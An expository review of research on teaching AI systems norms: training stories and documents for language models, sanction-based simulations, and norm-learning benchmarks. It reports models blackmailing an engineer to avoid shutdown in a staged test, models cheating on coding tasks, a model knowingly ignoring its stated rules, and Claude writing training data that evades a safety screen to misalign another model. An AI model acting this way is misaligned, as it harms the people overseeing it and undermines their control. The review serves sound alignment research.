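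Tice and colleagues also rewrote old novels to include a good AI, for instance by giving Huckleberry Finn a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. Models trained on these novels did considerably worse on the questions than models trained on the targeted documents. The researchers suggest that this is because most of a novel is plot and scenery. They also acknowledge that the targeted documents may have worked mainly because they resembled the test. A fair comparison would need long stories about the same dilemmas, which the researchers did not have.

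### Giving the reasons

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has had more success with fiction. Its researchers had earlier found that models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail in a staged scenario, for example by threatening to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that Claude took the scenario for the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a similar test when the AI had a name other than Claude.

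Kutasov and colleagues therefore generated stories in which an AI acts according to *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes in detail Anthropic's intentions for the model's values and behaviour. None of the stories were about blackmail or anything close to it. They trained one model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary chat transcripts, and compared it with a model trained only on the transcripts. The stories significantly reduced misbehaviour. A larger collection that combined stories with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

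About 12,000 of the stories also narrated the character's thoughts as it set boundaries, dealt with self-criticism or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. These stories include the reasons that Tollefsen found missing from her children's picture books. Adding them to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the inner monologue matters or whether any stories about a kind AI would have the same effect. Some of the improvement may also come from the extra training text.

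The clearest evidence that including reasons in training data helps comes from chat transcripts, not stories. The researchers trained Claude on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declines a chance to act unethically. The average rate of misbehaviour in three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent, although the training scenarios closely resembled the tests. When the assistant in the transcripts also discussed its values and its reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

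Transcripts in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice worked equally well with far less text. Claude normally rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without this step, the rate was 19 per cent, barely below where it had started.

*Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the research, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in the test, whereas Opus 4 blackmailed up to 96 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence for some models, such as Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios built like the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. The tests also measure only whether a model refrains from serious harm, so a model could pass them all and still free-ride in a public goods game.

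### Villains and bad norms

Stories are full of people who lie, steal and kill, and a system that learns from them could copy the wrong character. Riedl replied to this objection in Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), saying that people asked for a simple story about an everyday activity tend to describe what should happen. Their characters stand in line and don't steal. That answers the objection for Quixote, which learns from stories like these, but not for a language model trained on thousands of crime novels.

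Tice and colleagues' results suggest that villains can be useful. In many of their documents about good behaviour, the AI considers the bad option before rejecting it. The model trained on these documents did much better than the one trained on almost no text about AI. Goofus plays a similar role in the comic, since his panels show where Gallant's good behaviour stops. Unlike many novels, though, both the documents and the comic make it clear which action is wrong.

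The objection that the storytellers themselves may have bad norms is harder to answer. Harrison and Riedl tested Quixote on crowdsourced stories about a bank robbery, and the system rewarded the characters for carrying out the robbery as the storytellers described. Frazier and colleagues left out the older comics because manners had changed. They also removed racist and misogynistic plots from the writers' handbook, which shrank from 1,462 entries to 900. They point out that anyone who swapped the labels for Goofus and Gallant could train a system to prefer bad behaviour. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned. Claude succeeded mostly through fiction and role-play.

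The usual answer is to choose the stories carefully, but that requires a standard for choosing them. Riedl wanted AI to adopt the values of a particular society, but a society's stories may also praise its cruel customs. Anthropic avoids this problem by having its stories follow a written constitution, so whoever writes the constitution chooses the values.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Worried about amoral robots* raises a different problem, that heroes sometimes do the right thing by breaking the rules. A system like Quixote can't learn when to do this, because it only learns which events usually follow which. A model that has learned the reasons for a rule is more likely to recognise an exception, as people do when they let a customer skip the queue to get a spoon. Anthropic has been cautious about encouraging models to make exceptions. Its best transcripts of refusals came from an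 instruction that told the model to argue openly against a rule it found unjust, but by default to leave the final decision to people.

### When the situation changes

Stories are useful for teaching values only if their lessons carry over to situations the stories never described. OpenAI researchers tested this in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, using Tice and colleagues' documents and a model about the size of o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model. They compared three versions of the model. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AI behaving well, another on the same number about AI behaving badly, and the third on neither. All three were then trained to reason through problems in mathematics and programming.

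On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were small. In more realistic conversations, the versions that had read documents about good and bad AI behaviour mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the version that had read neither. On one test of concern for people's wellbeing, the version that had read about bad behaviour did better than the one that read about good behaviour. On agentic tasks, such as programming problems the model could pass only by cheating, the three versions did not differ significantly on average. The researchers suspect that the documents mainly made AI safety more prominent to the model, whether the AI in them behaved well or badly.

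These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's, where the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, but differences between the experiments could explain this. Anthropic's documents described Claude's character and principles in detail, and the later training rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI used only short scenarios and deliberately left out safety training, so nothing afterwards reinforced what the model had read.

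Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked more closely at how later training interferes. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading jobs to ships' crews under a charter. Under this charter, each job goes to the qualified crew that has had the fewest jobs that year, regardless of what it charges. No model could have read about this norm before, so the experiment also shows how well a model can learn an unfamiliar rule from documents.

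The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 examples of a clerk assigning jobs to crews. In every example, the crew the charter favoured was also the cheapest, so a clerk who cared only about money would have made the same choices. In later cases where the charter's choice was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. The researchers then changed 164 of the examples so that the clerk chose a cheaper crew over the one the charter favoured, and repeated the training. The resulting model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, although in conversation it still explained and endorsed the charter about as readily as before.

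Those 164 examples made up just 2 per cent of the total, but they were the only ones that showed which motive the clerk was supposed to have, which makes it less surprising that they outweighed the documents. An agent at work could easily meet similar evidence. For example, a purchasing agent that has read about fair dealing might be rewarded mostly for getting low prices.

Baines and colleagues also tested models on examples that this time all followed the charter but left out two of its seven clauses. Reading about the charter raised compliance with those two clauses from 19 to 53 per cent in one model and from 26 to 37 per cent in another. The gains were smaller when the documents only described the clauses without showing anyone applying them. This fits Hutto's view that people learn from worked examples more than from lists of rules.

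Finally, the researchers replaced the examples with reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous task. In a model that answered without reasoning first, having read about the charter raised compliance by 8 percentage points, down from 34 when the model learned from examples. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

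## Learning norms from sanctions in simulated worlds

A language model already knows a lot about norms from elsewhere when it joins a group, so it is hard to tell what it has learned from the group itself. Researchers can avoid this problem by using agents that have no language. Most of these agents start by moving at random around a small simulated world and learn by trial and error, so any norm they follow must be one they learned there. Much of this work dates from before 2025, and its agents are very simple by current standards. But the researchers knew exactly what went into them, which makes it easier to see how the learning works.

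### Why enforce a pointless rule?

Awá men, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill, and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine, since they shot most of their game with a shotgun. One man makes much longer arrows with brightly coloured feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

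*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) uses this case to introduce silly rules, which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. People who follow such rules may still care about them deeply. An AI system that learned to make arrows by copying only the steps that help the arrows fly would break the Awá's rules, just as the man in this case does.

They argue that groups have such rules because enforcing them provides information. Members need to know whether their neighbours would still punish a serious violation, and finding out from serious violations is risky. Rules about feathers or clothing let them check every day with little at stake.

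The researchers modelled this with groups of 100 members. In each interaction, two members, a potential victim and a bystander, meet an outsider who may break a rule. Some members are punishers, who always punish violations when they are bystanders and signal that they will, at a small loss to themselves. The outsider obeys if the bystander is a punisher and breaks the rule otherwise. When the rule is important, the victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 if not. When the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses. Members don't know how many punishers there are, but they revise their estimates after every interaction and can leave the group for good. Ignoring the loss from signalling, staying is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers.

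Silly interactions are added to the important ones, so members can observe more bystanders without taking more risks. This helps most when members are unsure how many of the others are punishers. For example, a member might estimate that 60 per cent of the group are punishers, but with only as much confidence as if she had met two people (1.2 punishers and 0.8 others, in the model's arithmetic). Meeting one non-punisher would lower her estimate to 40 per cent, and she may leave a group that was worth staying in. If she had as much confidence as someone who had met 50 people, the same meeting would lower her estimate only to 59 per cent.

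In one simulation, 60 per cent of members were punishers, but everyone had become unsure of this. When nine in ten interactions involved silly rules, about three-quarters of the groups survived the whole simulation, with an average of 50 members. Among groups with fewer silly rules, even the survivors lost most of their members before they stabilised. In another simulation, only 40 per cent were punishers, so members did better to leave. Groups with many silly rules broke up sooner because their members learned sooner that there were too few punishers.

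These benefits depend on signalling reducing payoffs only slightly. If each signal reduces a punisher's payoff by 0.02 and nine in ten interactions are silly, a punisher loses 0.2 to signalling for every important interaction. With 60 per cent punishers, a victim gains 0.2 on average from an important interaction, but each member is the victim only half the time and so expects to gain 0.1. Because this is less than the loss from signalling, punishers would do better to leave. When the researchers set the loss per signal at this level and gave members a reliable idea of how many punishers there were, the groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly.

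The members of these groups know all the rules from the start, so the model explains why a group might keep silly rules but not how anyone learns them. A practical implication for AI is that an agent unable to follow every rule should prioritize the important ones, which requires telling them apart from the silly ones. But if it ignores silly rules altogether, it may deprive people of evidence that rules are enforced. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether human drivers would become less sure that anyone enforces the rules of the road if large numbers of self-driving cars ignored the silly ones.

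Silly rules are also useful to experimenters, because an agent can't guess them from general knowledge. *Reading the Room* (2026) uses 48 of them to test language models.

### A taboo on harmless berries

Silly rules may also give learners practice at enforcing rules. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, trained agents to collect berries of 24 colours. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one colour was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, every further berry earned only 1 point. By then the agent had usually eaten many other berries, so it could not easily learn which colour was poisonous.

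People solve problems like this with customs they may not understand. Some Latin American groups add a handful of ash to the pot when they cook maize. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a disease that can be fatal. The cooks can generally explain the practice only as a tradition.

The agents could also fire a punishing beam, which took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. Köster and colleagues compared three versions of the game. In the first, no berry was taboo. In the second, the other agents saw any agent that ate the poisonous berry change colour, and whoever hit it with the beam received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. In the third, the same rule also applied to one harmless berry.

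The agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo, and they learned in stages. They first stopped firing at agents that had done nothing wrong, then became skilled at hitting those that had broken the taboo. They started to avoid the taboo berry only once punishment had become reliable.

The silly rule sped this up. Agents with two taboos had twice as many forbidden berries to avoid, but late in training they ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one. They were also better at avoiding the poison, probably because the extra violations early on gave every agent more experience of punishing and being punished.

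The silly rule, which added a second taboo, did less for the group's total earnings, raising them significantly only in the middle of training. Each justified punishment lowered the total by 20 points, because the target lost 35 and the punisher gained only 15, and each mistaken one lowered it by 55. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, the version published in 2022, states in its abstract that the second taboo "further improves overall returns", without limiting the claim to the middle of training. The second taboo did seem to have one lasting advantage, because some populations with a single taboo relapsed into punishing agents indiscriminately, while those with two did not.

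Köster and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the problem. The silly rule tended to help more when there were more kinds of berry or when the poison took longer to work, although the pattern was uneven.

The experiment left out two of the hardest parts of learning a norm. The simulation defined what counted as a violation and marked the violators, and it rewarded anyone who punished them. In the game with forty tokens, each player would rather leave the punishing to someone else. In the simulation, a successful punishment earned nearly as much as four berries, so agents had good reason to punish violators before others did. The results show that agents can learn to follow and enforce rules set by others, provided they are rewarded for enforcement.

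### Punishing what others punish

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) had agents work out for themselves what counted as a violation. They reasoned that people can often observe a sanction without knowing the motives of those involved, as when a driver hears one car honk at another. In most of their experiments, every agent learned of every sanction, as people might through gossip or self-driving cars through a shared database.

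Their method has four steps:

1. Whenever one agent is close enough to hit another with a punishing beam, the system records what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval.
2. Each agent trains its own classifier, a neural network that looks at a scene and estimates the probability, p, that a member of the group would fire.
3. An agent that fires gets a bonus if its classifier put p at 50 per cent or more. If p was lower, it gets a penalty, which in the main experiments was twice the size of the bonus. Holding fire earns neither.
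4. Each agent learns by trial and error to maximise its ordinary reward plus these bonuses and penalties.

Training adjusts the classifier to minimize its average error. If p is the predicted probability that an agent fires, the error is −log(p) for a scene in which the agent fired and −log(1 − p) for one in which it didn't, so confident mistakes count heavily. When p is 0.9, the error is about 0.1 if the agent fires and about 2.3 if it doesn't.

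Agents learn to comply in order to avoid the beam's penalties, not because the method rewards compliance directly. One hit freezes an agent for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards takes away 10 points and removes the agent from the game for another 25 steps.

The method can turn a chance pattern into a norm. Suppose that in the early, mostly random firing, agents that plant blue berries happen to get hit slightly less often than others. The classifiers learn this pattern, the bonuses and penalties strengthen it, and it then shows up more clearly in the new records.

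Vinitsky and colleagues tested the method in two games. In the first, sixteen agents could plant red, green or blue berries. Each colour grew faster the more of it there was, so the group did best if everyone planted the same one. Half the agents earned 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half earned 2 for green and 1 for any other. Planting took time away from eating, so each agent had a reason to leave it to the others. An agent took on the colour of the berry it had last planted and tended to turn grey when it ate, which made free-riders easy to spot. In the second game, agents could clean two kinds of pollution, and apples grew only if the agents concentrated on one kind.

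The researchers compared these agents with similar ones without the bonuses or penalties. In the berry game, the agents with the classifier came closer to planting a single colour, which on average made up more than half the berries. They also earned more in total, even counting the reward lost to punishment. In the pollution game, they settled on one kind to clean and again earned more. They punished about as often as the other agents in the berry game and more often in the pollution game, so the gains came from a change in whom they punished.

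Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. Every agent earns 1 point per berry when all the berries are blue. If they were all red, half the agents would earn 2 and the rest would still earn 1. But the first agents to replant would have to do the work and risk punishment. This fits Boyd and Richerson's argument about punishment, since settling on blue left half the group worse off without benefiting anyone.

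In further tests in the pollution game, agents that learned only from sanctions they saw themselves still did better than agents without the classifier, but not as well as when all sanctions were public. This matters outside the laboratory, where an agent would rarely hear about every sanction.

The researchers also had to stop training the classifiers early on, because when training continued, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. They suggest two possible reasons. Once punishment has eliminated a behaviour, the classifier gets no new examples of it and may stop labelling it as disapproved. Stray hits on cooperating agents may also train the classifier to label cooperation as disapproved. Stopping the training solved the problem in these games, but an agent whose classifier no longer learns can't detect changes in its group's rules.

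The classifier also judged each scene from a single image, so it could learn only norms whose violation leaves a visible trace, which excludes norms such as keeping promises. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a child who still has chocolate on his face after stealing a cookie.

### Joining a group of strangers

These agents all learned together, so their success doesn't show that a newcomer could fit into an established group. DeepMind's Melting Pot is a collection of games for testing this kind of ability. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) presented the first version, which had about 85 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes an expanded version with more than 50 games and 250 scenarios.

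Developers can train their agents in a game for as long as they like. The test then places those agents among others they have never encountered. In "visitor mode", the unfamiliar agents are in the majority, and the test is often whether a newcomer can observe their conventions and norms and follow them without retraining. In "resident mode", the unfamiliar agents are in the minority, and the test is usually whether the developers' agents can keep cooperating when the others are present.

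The main score, the average reward of the agents under test, is an imperfect measure of whether they have learned a norm. In the game with forty tokens, a visitor who free-rode on three contributors would score higher than one who contributed, unless somebody punished her. Agapiou and colleagues suggest also measuring what happens to the rest of the group, which would reveal the free-riding because the other three would earn less.

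### Inferring a rule from what people avoid

In a group that keeps its rules, a newcomer may wait a long time to see anyone punished. She can still learn from what people avoid doing. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that do this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

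P(norm | behaviour) = P(behaviour | norm) × P(norm) / P(behaviour)

The left side is the probability that a norm exists, given the behaviour the agent has seen. To calculate it, the agent needs to know how probable the norm was beforehand and how well the norm predicts the behaviour.

For example, suppose a building has two doors, and a newcomer thinks there is a 0.1 probability that the left one is forbidden. She assumes that people use the left door half the time if it is allowed and 5 per cent of the time if it is forbidden. She then watches five people take the right door. The probability of this is 0.95⁵, or about 0.774, if the left door is forbidden, and 0.5⁵, or about 0.031, if it is allowed. Weighting these by her initial beliefs gives 0.1 × 0.774 = 0.077 and 0.9 × 0.031 = 0.028. Her new probability that the left door is forbidden is 0.077 / (0.077 + 0.028), or about 0.73.

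Now a sixth person takes the left door, and a bystander shouts at him. Suppose bystanders shout at half the people who use a forbidden door, but at only 1 per cent of those who use an allowed one. The middle column below shows how many times more likely each event is if the left door is forbidden than if it is allowed.

| What the newcomer sees | How much more probable if forbidden | Her belief that the left door is forbidden |
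|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 0.10 |
| Five people take the right door | 24.8 times | 0.73 |
| A sixth takes the left door | 0.1 times | 0.22 |
| A bystander shouts at him | 50 times | 0.93 |

The single shout is about twice as strong a piece of evidence as the five people who took the right door. People might choose the right door for many reasons, such as convenience, but they seldom shout at someone for using an allowed door. The strength of this evidence depends on how rare such shouting is. If bystanders in this building shouted at people using an allowed door 10 per cent of the time, the newcomer's belief would rise only to 0.58. She also has to work out why the man was shouted at, since it may have been for wearing muddy boots.

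Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that a sanction provides both evidence of a norm and a motive to follow it, but they left sanctions out of their experiments to study how agents learn what the norms are without them. Their agents lived in a world with apples to eat, a river to keep clean, and patches of territory. Each agent looked like a "cleaner", a "farmer" or an "egalitarian", and some rules applied to only one of these roles. The learner started by giving each of 68 possible rules a probability of 0.05.

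To judge how well a rule predicted behaviour, the learner worked out what an agent that wanted apples would do if the rule existed. The more an action would benefit such an agent, the more likely the learner thought it was. If an agent walks past a ripe apple on someone else's land, that is therefore good evidence of a rule against taking it. The learner also assumed that everyone else already knew the rules and that the same rules applied to everyone. These assumptions aren't always true, but they meant the learner didn't have to work out what each of the others believed.

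The learner watched three experienced agents that followed five rules. It picked up most of the rules within 300 steps, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods had needed millions. It had trouble learning the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand them over and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that no such duty existed.

The learner also accepted many rules that the others weren't following. By the end it had accepted 83 per cent of the real rules on average, but only 32 per cent of the rules it had accepted were real. Some of the mistakes were near-duplicates of real rules, such as a duty to clean the river at a slightly different level of dirt. Others came from coincidence. The cleaner kept the river fairly clean, so the learner never saw anyone move while the river was more than 55 per cent dirty, and it concluded that moving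 then was forbidden. A newcomer to the building with two doors could make the same mistake if the left door were stuck.

In another experiment, agents died and novices replaced them. A rule against taking apples from sparse patches survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even when agents lived for 600. Each obligation applied to a single role, so a novice had few examples to learn from. Agents that were unsure of an obligation also sometimes gave up halfway, which left the next generation with even less evidence.

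Finally, the researchers put three learners together with no established rules. Each experimented with following rules that might exist, and the others mistook this for evidence that the rules did exist, as happens in pluralistic ignorance. The group eventually agreed on a set of norms, many of them silly, such as not moving while facing east.

All these agents complied because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built them to. They lost 1 point for breaking a prohibition they were sure of, the same amount they earned by eating an apple. The researchers argue that motivation matters less for machines, since designers can often build in the motivation to comply. That is true of agents like these, whose designers write the reward function, but less clearly true of language models. The model that Baines and colleagues trained could recite its charter and still choose the cheapest crew.

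### Learning how generous a group is

An agent could also try to learn what the members of a group value, and then work out how to act. One way to learn this is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain people's behaviour. The program guesses a reward, trains an agent to pursue it, compares what the agent does with what people did, and adjusts the guess to reduce the difference. It repeats these steps many times.

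Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, applied this method to a cooking game. They recruited 300 American adults, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each player made onion soup next to a second cook, who had to walk much further for onions and called for help. The player could pass the second cook an onion, but this left less time to make soup. Players didn't know that the second cook was a computer program. In the first round, Latino participants gave away 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White participants 0.14.

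The researchers then trained one agent on each group's first round. On a scale where having onions in one's own pot was worth 1, the program inferred that the other cook having an onion was worth 0.27 to the Latino group and 0.08 to the White group. The agent trained on Latino players also put a higher value on sharing in six kitchens with different layouts.

Oliveira and colleagues next gave the agents a different task, deciding repeatedly whether to keep their money or donate some to a poorer agent. The agent trained on Latino players donated more. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers had decided by hand that "the other cook has an onion" corresponded to "the other agent has money", and had carried over the same values. An agent that puts more value on the other agent having money can be expected to donate more. The researchers did not have people play the donation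 game, so they can't say whether the two groups would differ in it.

It is also doubtful that the agents learned a cultural norm. In the second round, the computer program helped half the participants, who then roughly doubled their sharing in the third round, while the others shared about as much as before. The difference between White and Latino participants was statistically significant only in the first round. Being helped once therefore clearly affected how generous people were, but the agents could not learn this because their reward did not depend on what the other cook had done earlier. The groups also differed in gender as well as culture. Women made up 78 per cent of the White participants and 52 per cent of the Latino ones, and the researchers found signs that gender influenced behaviour too.

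The amount people share also doesn't reveal whether they are following a norm. Players may have passed onions because they thought others expected it or because they wanted to be kind, and either motive can produce the same behaviour. The difference would show if someone stopped sharing, since people would disapprove only if there was a norm.

### What the designers decide in advance

In the berry and pollution games, every agent knew that the beam meant disapproval, but real sanctions are often ambiguous. Vinitsky and colleagues note that drivers honk to warn each other of danger as well as to complain, and that people usually work out the meaning from context. A purchasing agent that gets a slow reply from a supplier would have to decide whether the supplier was offended or just busy. Experiments in which the designers define the sanctions can't show whether an agent could make this judgement.

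Vinitsky and colleagues also chose to reward their agents for punishing whatever the group punished, which leaves open whether agents would do so without that reward. Agents trained this way would enforce a cruel rule as readily as a useful one. The researchers acknowledge that in some games their method might produce only harmful or deeply unfair norms. They consider this a strength for modelling human societies, which have many such norms, but it would be a serious fault in an agent that people relied on.

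Oliveira and colleagues warn that an agent that learns from a group's behaviour could also pick up its prejudices. To block discrimination, they suggest filtering both what the agent learns and what it does. This filtering, like the choice of training stories, requires a separate standard for acceptable behaviour.

The learner is also limited to the rules on its list. It in effect gives any other rule a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise under Bayes' rule. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's list had 68 rules about apples, dirt, payment and a few other features of a very small world. Nobody could write out every rule that a village or a company might have. The researchers suggest that language models could help by judging which norms are likely in the first place, or whether an action complies with a norm stated in ordinary words.

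## Can a language model learn the norms of a group it has just joined?

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner could consider only the 68 rules on its list, whereas a language model can put any rule it suspects into ordinary words. But it may recall a norm instead of learning it. For example, a robot run by a language model may join the back of the queue in a café because it already knows that people queue in cafés. If the queue at this café bends to the left, and the robot learns to stand where the regulars would, it has learned a norm it could not have known in advance.

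### Recalling a norm at the right moment

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests models' recall of social norms in 550 simulated scenes. The scenes cover eleven kinds of errand, including picking up a parcel where others are waiting and looking for a ball in a friend's house. In each scene, a model sees a first-person picture, receives an instruction and plans a series of actions. In one example, the model is told to go to a bin across the road. The picture shows a crosswalk, but the instruction doesn't mention it. Since the model can reach the bin with or without the crosswalk, its route shows whether it applied the norm.

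GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro achieved the goal in 67.4 per cent of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7 per cent. A broad reminder, such as "Please follow traffic rules", raised compliance to 43.9 per cent, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8 per cent.

Models like these can predict what Americans find acceptable, so they have presumably learned that pedestrians use crosswalks. When the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro five general norms retrieved from NormBank, compliance rose only from 21.6 to 24.5 per cent. When they instead described the relevant part of the scene without stating any rule, for example that several people were already standing in line near the pickup point, compliance rose to 67.1 per cent. The retrieved norms may not always have been relevant, since nobody checked them, but the second result suggests that Gemini had already learned most of the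 norms and failed to identify when a scene called for them.

Compliance also depended heavily on the errand. Without a reminder, the models avoided interrupting a conversation 69 per cent of the time, but they never put a mop back after using it or washed a plate after eating from it. Both norms require an extra action after the errand is done, and the models decided when they had finished. Part of the low overall score may therefore come from models stopping as soon as they had done what the instruction asked.

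### Fifty norms to discover

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests norm learning by hiding 50 arbitrary norms, written in the tradition of silly rules, in a small grid world. A newcomer enters a café with six to ten agents, including itself. It has an errand, such as ordering at the counter or taking a seat, and must then leave. At each step it moves one square or waits. The other agents are simple programs with their own errands, and their orange, green or blue shirts show their social group.

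The norms fall into four families:

- Access norms limit where agents may go. For example, nobody may leave by the left door.
- Procedure norms limit how or when an agent may move, such as only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination norms fix the shape of the queue at the counter, which may zigzag or run along the wall.
- Allocation norms decide who gets a shared resource. Agents in orange may have to sit in the top-left corner, or a marked zone may hold only two agents at a time.

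Agents can break the norm, but a red cross that everyone can see then appears on the offender for one step. One of the programs ignores the norm, so the newcomer may see another agent punished. At every step, the model writes down its best guess at the norm and how confident it is.

After 200 steps, the researchers fix the model's final guess and test it in six new episodes, three in the café and three in another setting, such as a pharmacy. The main score, joint success, is the share of episodes in which the newcomer completes its errand without breaking the norm. The shortest route breaks the norm in every test episode, so a newcomer that always took it would score zero.

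| Joint success (%) | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All, same café | All, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best human result for each norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

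Four small open models scored between 0 and 3.3 per cent in the café. Li and colleagues also trained reinforcement-learning programs from scratch for a million steps, with a separate program for each norm. The better of two designs averaged 12.7 per cent in the café and 2 per cent elsewhere. The leading language models therefore learned much more from 200 steps than these programs did from a million, and most of what they learned carried over to a new place.

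Fifty people each attempted two of the 25 norms, so about four people tried each one, and the human figure of 88 per cent counts only the best person on each norm. It shows that people can learn these norms, but not that the average person would beat Claude Opus 5. Developers have since released stronger models.

### Whose mistakes the models learned from

The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps, then levelled off well short of the right answer, even though the models kept breaking norms and seeing the penalties. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to rate the accuracy of every guess, and human raters agreed with about 70 per cent of a sample of its ratings.

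According to these ratings, guesses improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after someone else's, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. Most human participants said they had relied either on watching others or equally on watching others and their own violations.

In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another social group. It kept that conclusion from step 40 to step 96, even though other agents made 173 such moves without receiving a cross. It revised the conclusion only when one of its own moves drew a penalty.

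A model can reasonably treat these kinds of evidence somewhat differently, since a single compliant act is usually weak evidence about the norm. But each of those 173 moves directly contradicted the model's belief, which implied a penalty that never came. The moves also occurred about three times per step on average, so detecting them didn't require a long memory.

But the design of the test may partly explain the general pattern. In the prompts that Li and colleagues published, the newcomer gets a written notice when it has broken the norm. The record of that violation stays in its memory, which holds the last ten steps and up to five earlier steps on which it was penalised. When another agent breaks the norm, the only sign is the red cross in the current picture. One step later the cross is gone, and the stored text lists where the others stood but not which of them were penalised. Unless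 the model made a note in its reasoning or its guess, it has lost evidence that a person watching the same café could remember.

Li and colleagues did not report a version that recorded everyone's violations in the same way, so it is unclear how much of the difference would remain. The result shows only how these models learn with this particular memory, and it may understate what they could learn from others.

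Simulated group chats give some reason to think language models can learn a new group's norms. In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) placed models in chats whose other members followed a hidden norm, such as meeting bad news with a dark joke instead of sympathy, and reacted when the model broke it. Claude Opus 4.7 apologised or changed its behaviour after 84.3 per cent of these reactions. It also tended to break the norm less often after its first violation if it had seen more examples beforehand (a correlation of −0.33). The correlation was −0.24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four open-weight models showed no clear relationship. These correlations are only suggestive, because a model would take longer to break an easy norm, and so see more examples first, and would also break it less often afterwards.

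### Seeing the pattern and knowing to look for it

NormGym also requires spatial reasoning, so a model that scored badly might have understood the norm but been unable to plan a route that complied with it. As a check on this, GPT-5.6 Sol was told the norm. Its score rose from 44.0 to 90.7 per cent, which shows that planning was seldom the problem. On the queueing norms alone, its score rose from 20.8 to 91.7 per cent.

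This check doesn't cover the spatial reasoning needed to discover a norm. To learn that a queue zigzags, a model has to recognise the shape from a picture and a list of row and column numbers, which is harder than joining a queue whose shape it already knows. Asking the model to describe where the others were standing, without mentioning norms, would help to distinguish poor spatial perception from poor social learning. The overall score probably combines several skills, because the two best models had different weaknesses. Claude Opus 5 did well on queues and badly on allocation, while queues were by far GPT-5.6 Sol's worst family.

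*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) avoids the spatial problem by testing models in text alone. It showed them a group chat whose members followed some local norm, such as answering yes-or-no questions with only "yes" or "no", and asked for the next message. Eight models averaged 33.2 per cent. The test included only scenarios in which a model's usual reply broke the norm, which partly explains the low score. Still, the examples in the chat were often not enough to change the models' habits.

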